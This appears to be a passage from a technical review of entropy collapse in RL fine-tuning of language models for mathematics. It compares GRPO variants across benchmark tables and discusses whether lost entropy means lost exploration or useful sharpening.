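For example, if D = 3 and U = 1, then λ = 0.5. The increase becomes 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 and the decrease becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so they cancel. The method needs no probability ratios and takes one gradient step per batch.

The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter mathematical Qwen model. Except where noted, the methods took eight gradient steps per batch.

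| Method | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2024, solved in at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01 | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| GRPO, one step | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| OPEFO, one step | 52.4% | 62.4% |

OPEFO beat ordinary GRPO by 6.9 points, but 4.6 of those points came from taking one step per batch with a higher learning rate. Entropy still collapsed in the run with those settings, so most of the improvement did not depend on preserving it. The entropy bonus raised entropy but reduced the share of problems that the model ever solved.

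The remaining 2.3 points are hard to explain. Xu and colleagues report that λ averaged about 0.001 over the run, which would change the weight of a typical update by a tenth of a percent. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to matter much, and some of the difference may be chance.

### Comparing methods at different levels of entropy

In November 2025, Jin and colleagues compared many of these remedies under the same conditions, with four gradient steps per batch. As a control for Clip-Cov, they dropped the gradients of the same number of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

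| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Random clipping | 0.06 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Adaptive coefficient | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |

Final entropy varied by a factor of 30, but average accuracy varied by less than 2 points and did not consistently rise or fall with entropy. Choosing tokens by covariance gave no better accuracy than choosing them at random. Jin and colleagues' own method gives less weight to tokens with positive advantages whenever entropy falls below 0.2. It scored highest, at 45.7 percent, but this was less than a point above GRPO.

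Higher entropy did have other benefits. Compared with GRPO, every alternative in the table solved more problems at least once. After ordinary GRPO training, the model assigned its wrong responses nearly as much probability as its correct ones, and adding an entropy bonus with a small positive coefficient reduced this overconfidence.

Yu and colleagues (2026) trained general-purpose Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems. They compared six methods, including EP-GRPO, which uses entropy to adjust advantages, and GTPO, which limits growth in entropy. The table shows accuracy from one response per problem, with the model always picking the most likely token.

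| Method | 3B, MATH500 | 3B, solved at least once in 64 | 7B, MATH500 | 7B, solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6% | 92.8% | 36.0% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 68.6% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 73.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

Ranking the methods by entropy did not predict their ranking by accuracy. GTPO's entropy was close to zero after a quarter of the training, yet it reached 61 and 71 percent on MATH500. At both model sizes, it also had the lowest number of problems solved in at least one attempt.

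Clip-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks on a 3-billion-parameter model but failed on a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 (the paper's results table gives 72.8 percent for the earlier step). Its responses ran up to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. In most updates around the failure, all responses to a problem earned the same reward and no token met Clip-Cov's criterion, so the model had little signal to help it recover. The study used one random seed per method, so it does not show how often this happens.

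### Lost exploration or useful sharpening?

One view is that lost entropy means lost exploration, which eventually limits progress. Besides the law of Cui and colleagues, its supporters can cite a result by Shen, which Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, give as

$$\|\nabla V\| \le 2H$$

The size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. When entropy is 0.01 nats, the gradient cannot exceed 0.02, so a policy whose entropy has collapsed learns slowly from its own samples. Chen and colleagues therefore vary the clipping limits to keep entropy high early in training and reduce it later. The bound is weaker evidence for keeping entropy high than it looks, because common optimisers enlarge small gradients and because the gradient also vanishes when a policy has found the right answers.

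The opposing view is that falling entropy is often useful sharpening, since a model that has learned to solve a problem should assign high probability to its next step. The high accuracy of collapsed policies supports this, as does Yu and colleagues' further finding that token entropy was higher in failed responses than in successful ones for every model they compared. But sharpening cannot be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues saw entropy fall even with random rewards.

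The dispute over pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, bears on whether keeping entropy up helps. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent. Its average accuracy is 26 percent, and its expected pass@64 is 86 percent. If training raises the first rate to 95 percent and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises to 47.5 percent, but expected pass@64 falls to 50 percent.

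*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found, according to Yu and colleagues, that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at sampling solutions it could already reach, and can reduce the number of problems it solves when given many attempts at each. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing in *ProRL* that much longer training, with periodic resets of the reference model, can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

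Jin and colleagues' results suggest that whether preserving entropy helps depends partly on the method. They used AIME 2025 to choose which version of each model to test, so the other four mathematics benchmarks are a fairer guide. On those, pass@64 averaged 77.1 percent before training and 74.9 percent after GRPO, but between 78.9 and 81.5 percent for the five alternatives in the table. Preserving entropy did not protect skills outside mathematics. On a test of following instructions, pass@64 fell from 80.5 percent to 70.4 percent with GRPO and to 66.2 percent with the higher clipping limit. In the study by Yu and colleagues, most methods roughly doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's single-response accuracy, but none raised its pass@64 above the starting level of 94.8 percent, which left little room for improvement.

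Average entropy alone cannot show whether keeping entropy up helps, because it does not show which responses disappeared. Suppose a model gives four equally likely responses to a problem, two correct ones that use different strategies and two wrong ones. Entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.69 nats whether training removes both wrong responses or one wrong response and one correct one. In the second case, accuracy stays at 50 percent and the model loses a way of solving the problem.

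Yu and colleagues therefore measured entropy separately for correct and incorrect responses, and grouped correct solutions by strategy. After training, the effective number of strategies was 84 to 99.9 percent of its original value. Methods that retained more strategies generally had higher pass@64, but this could be a coincidence because there were only five or six methods per model size.

A stronger test would be to take models with equal accuracy but different numbers of remaining strategies and train them further on problems that the original model never solves, even in thousands of attempts. If lost entropy limits progress, the models with more strategies should solve more of these problems. If the lost entropy came mostly from errors and alternative wordings, all the models should do about equally well.
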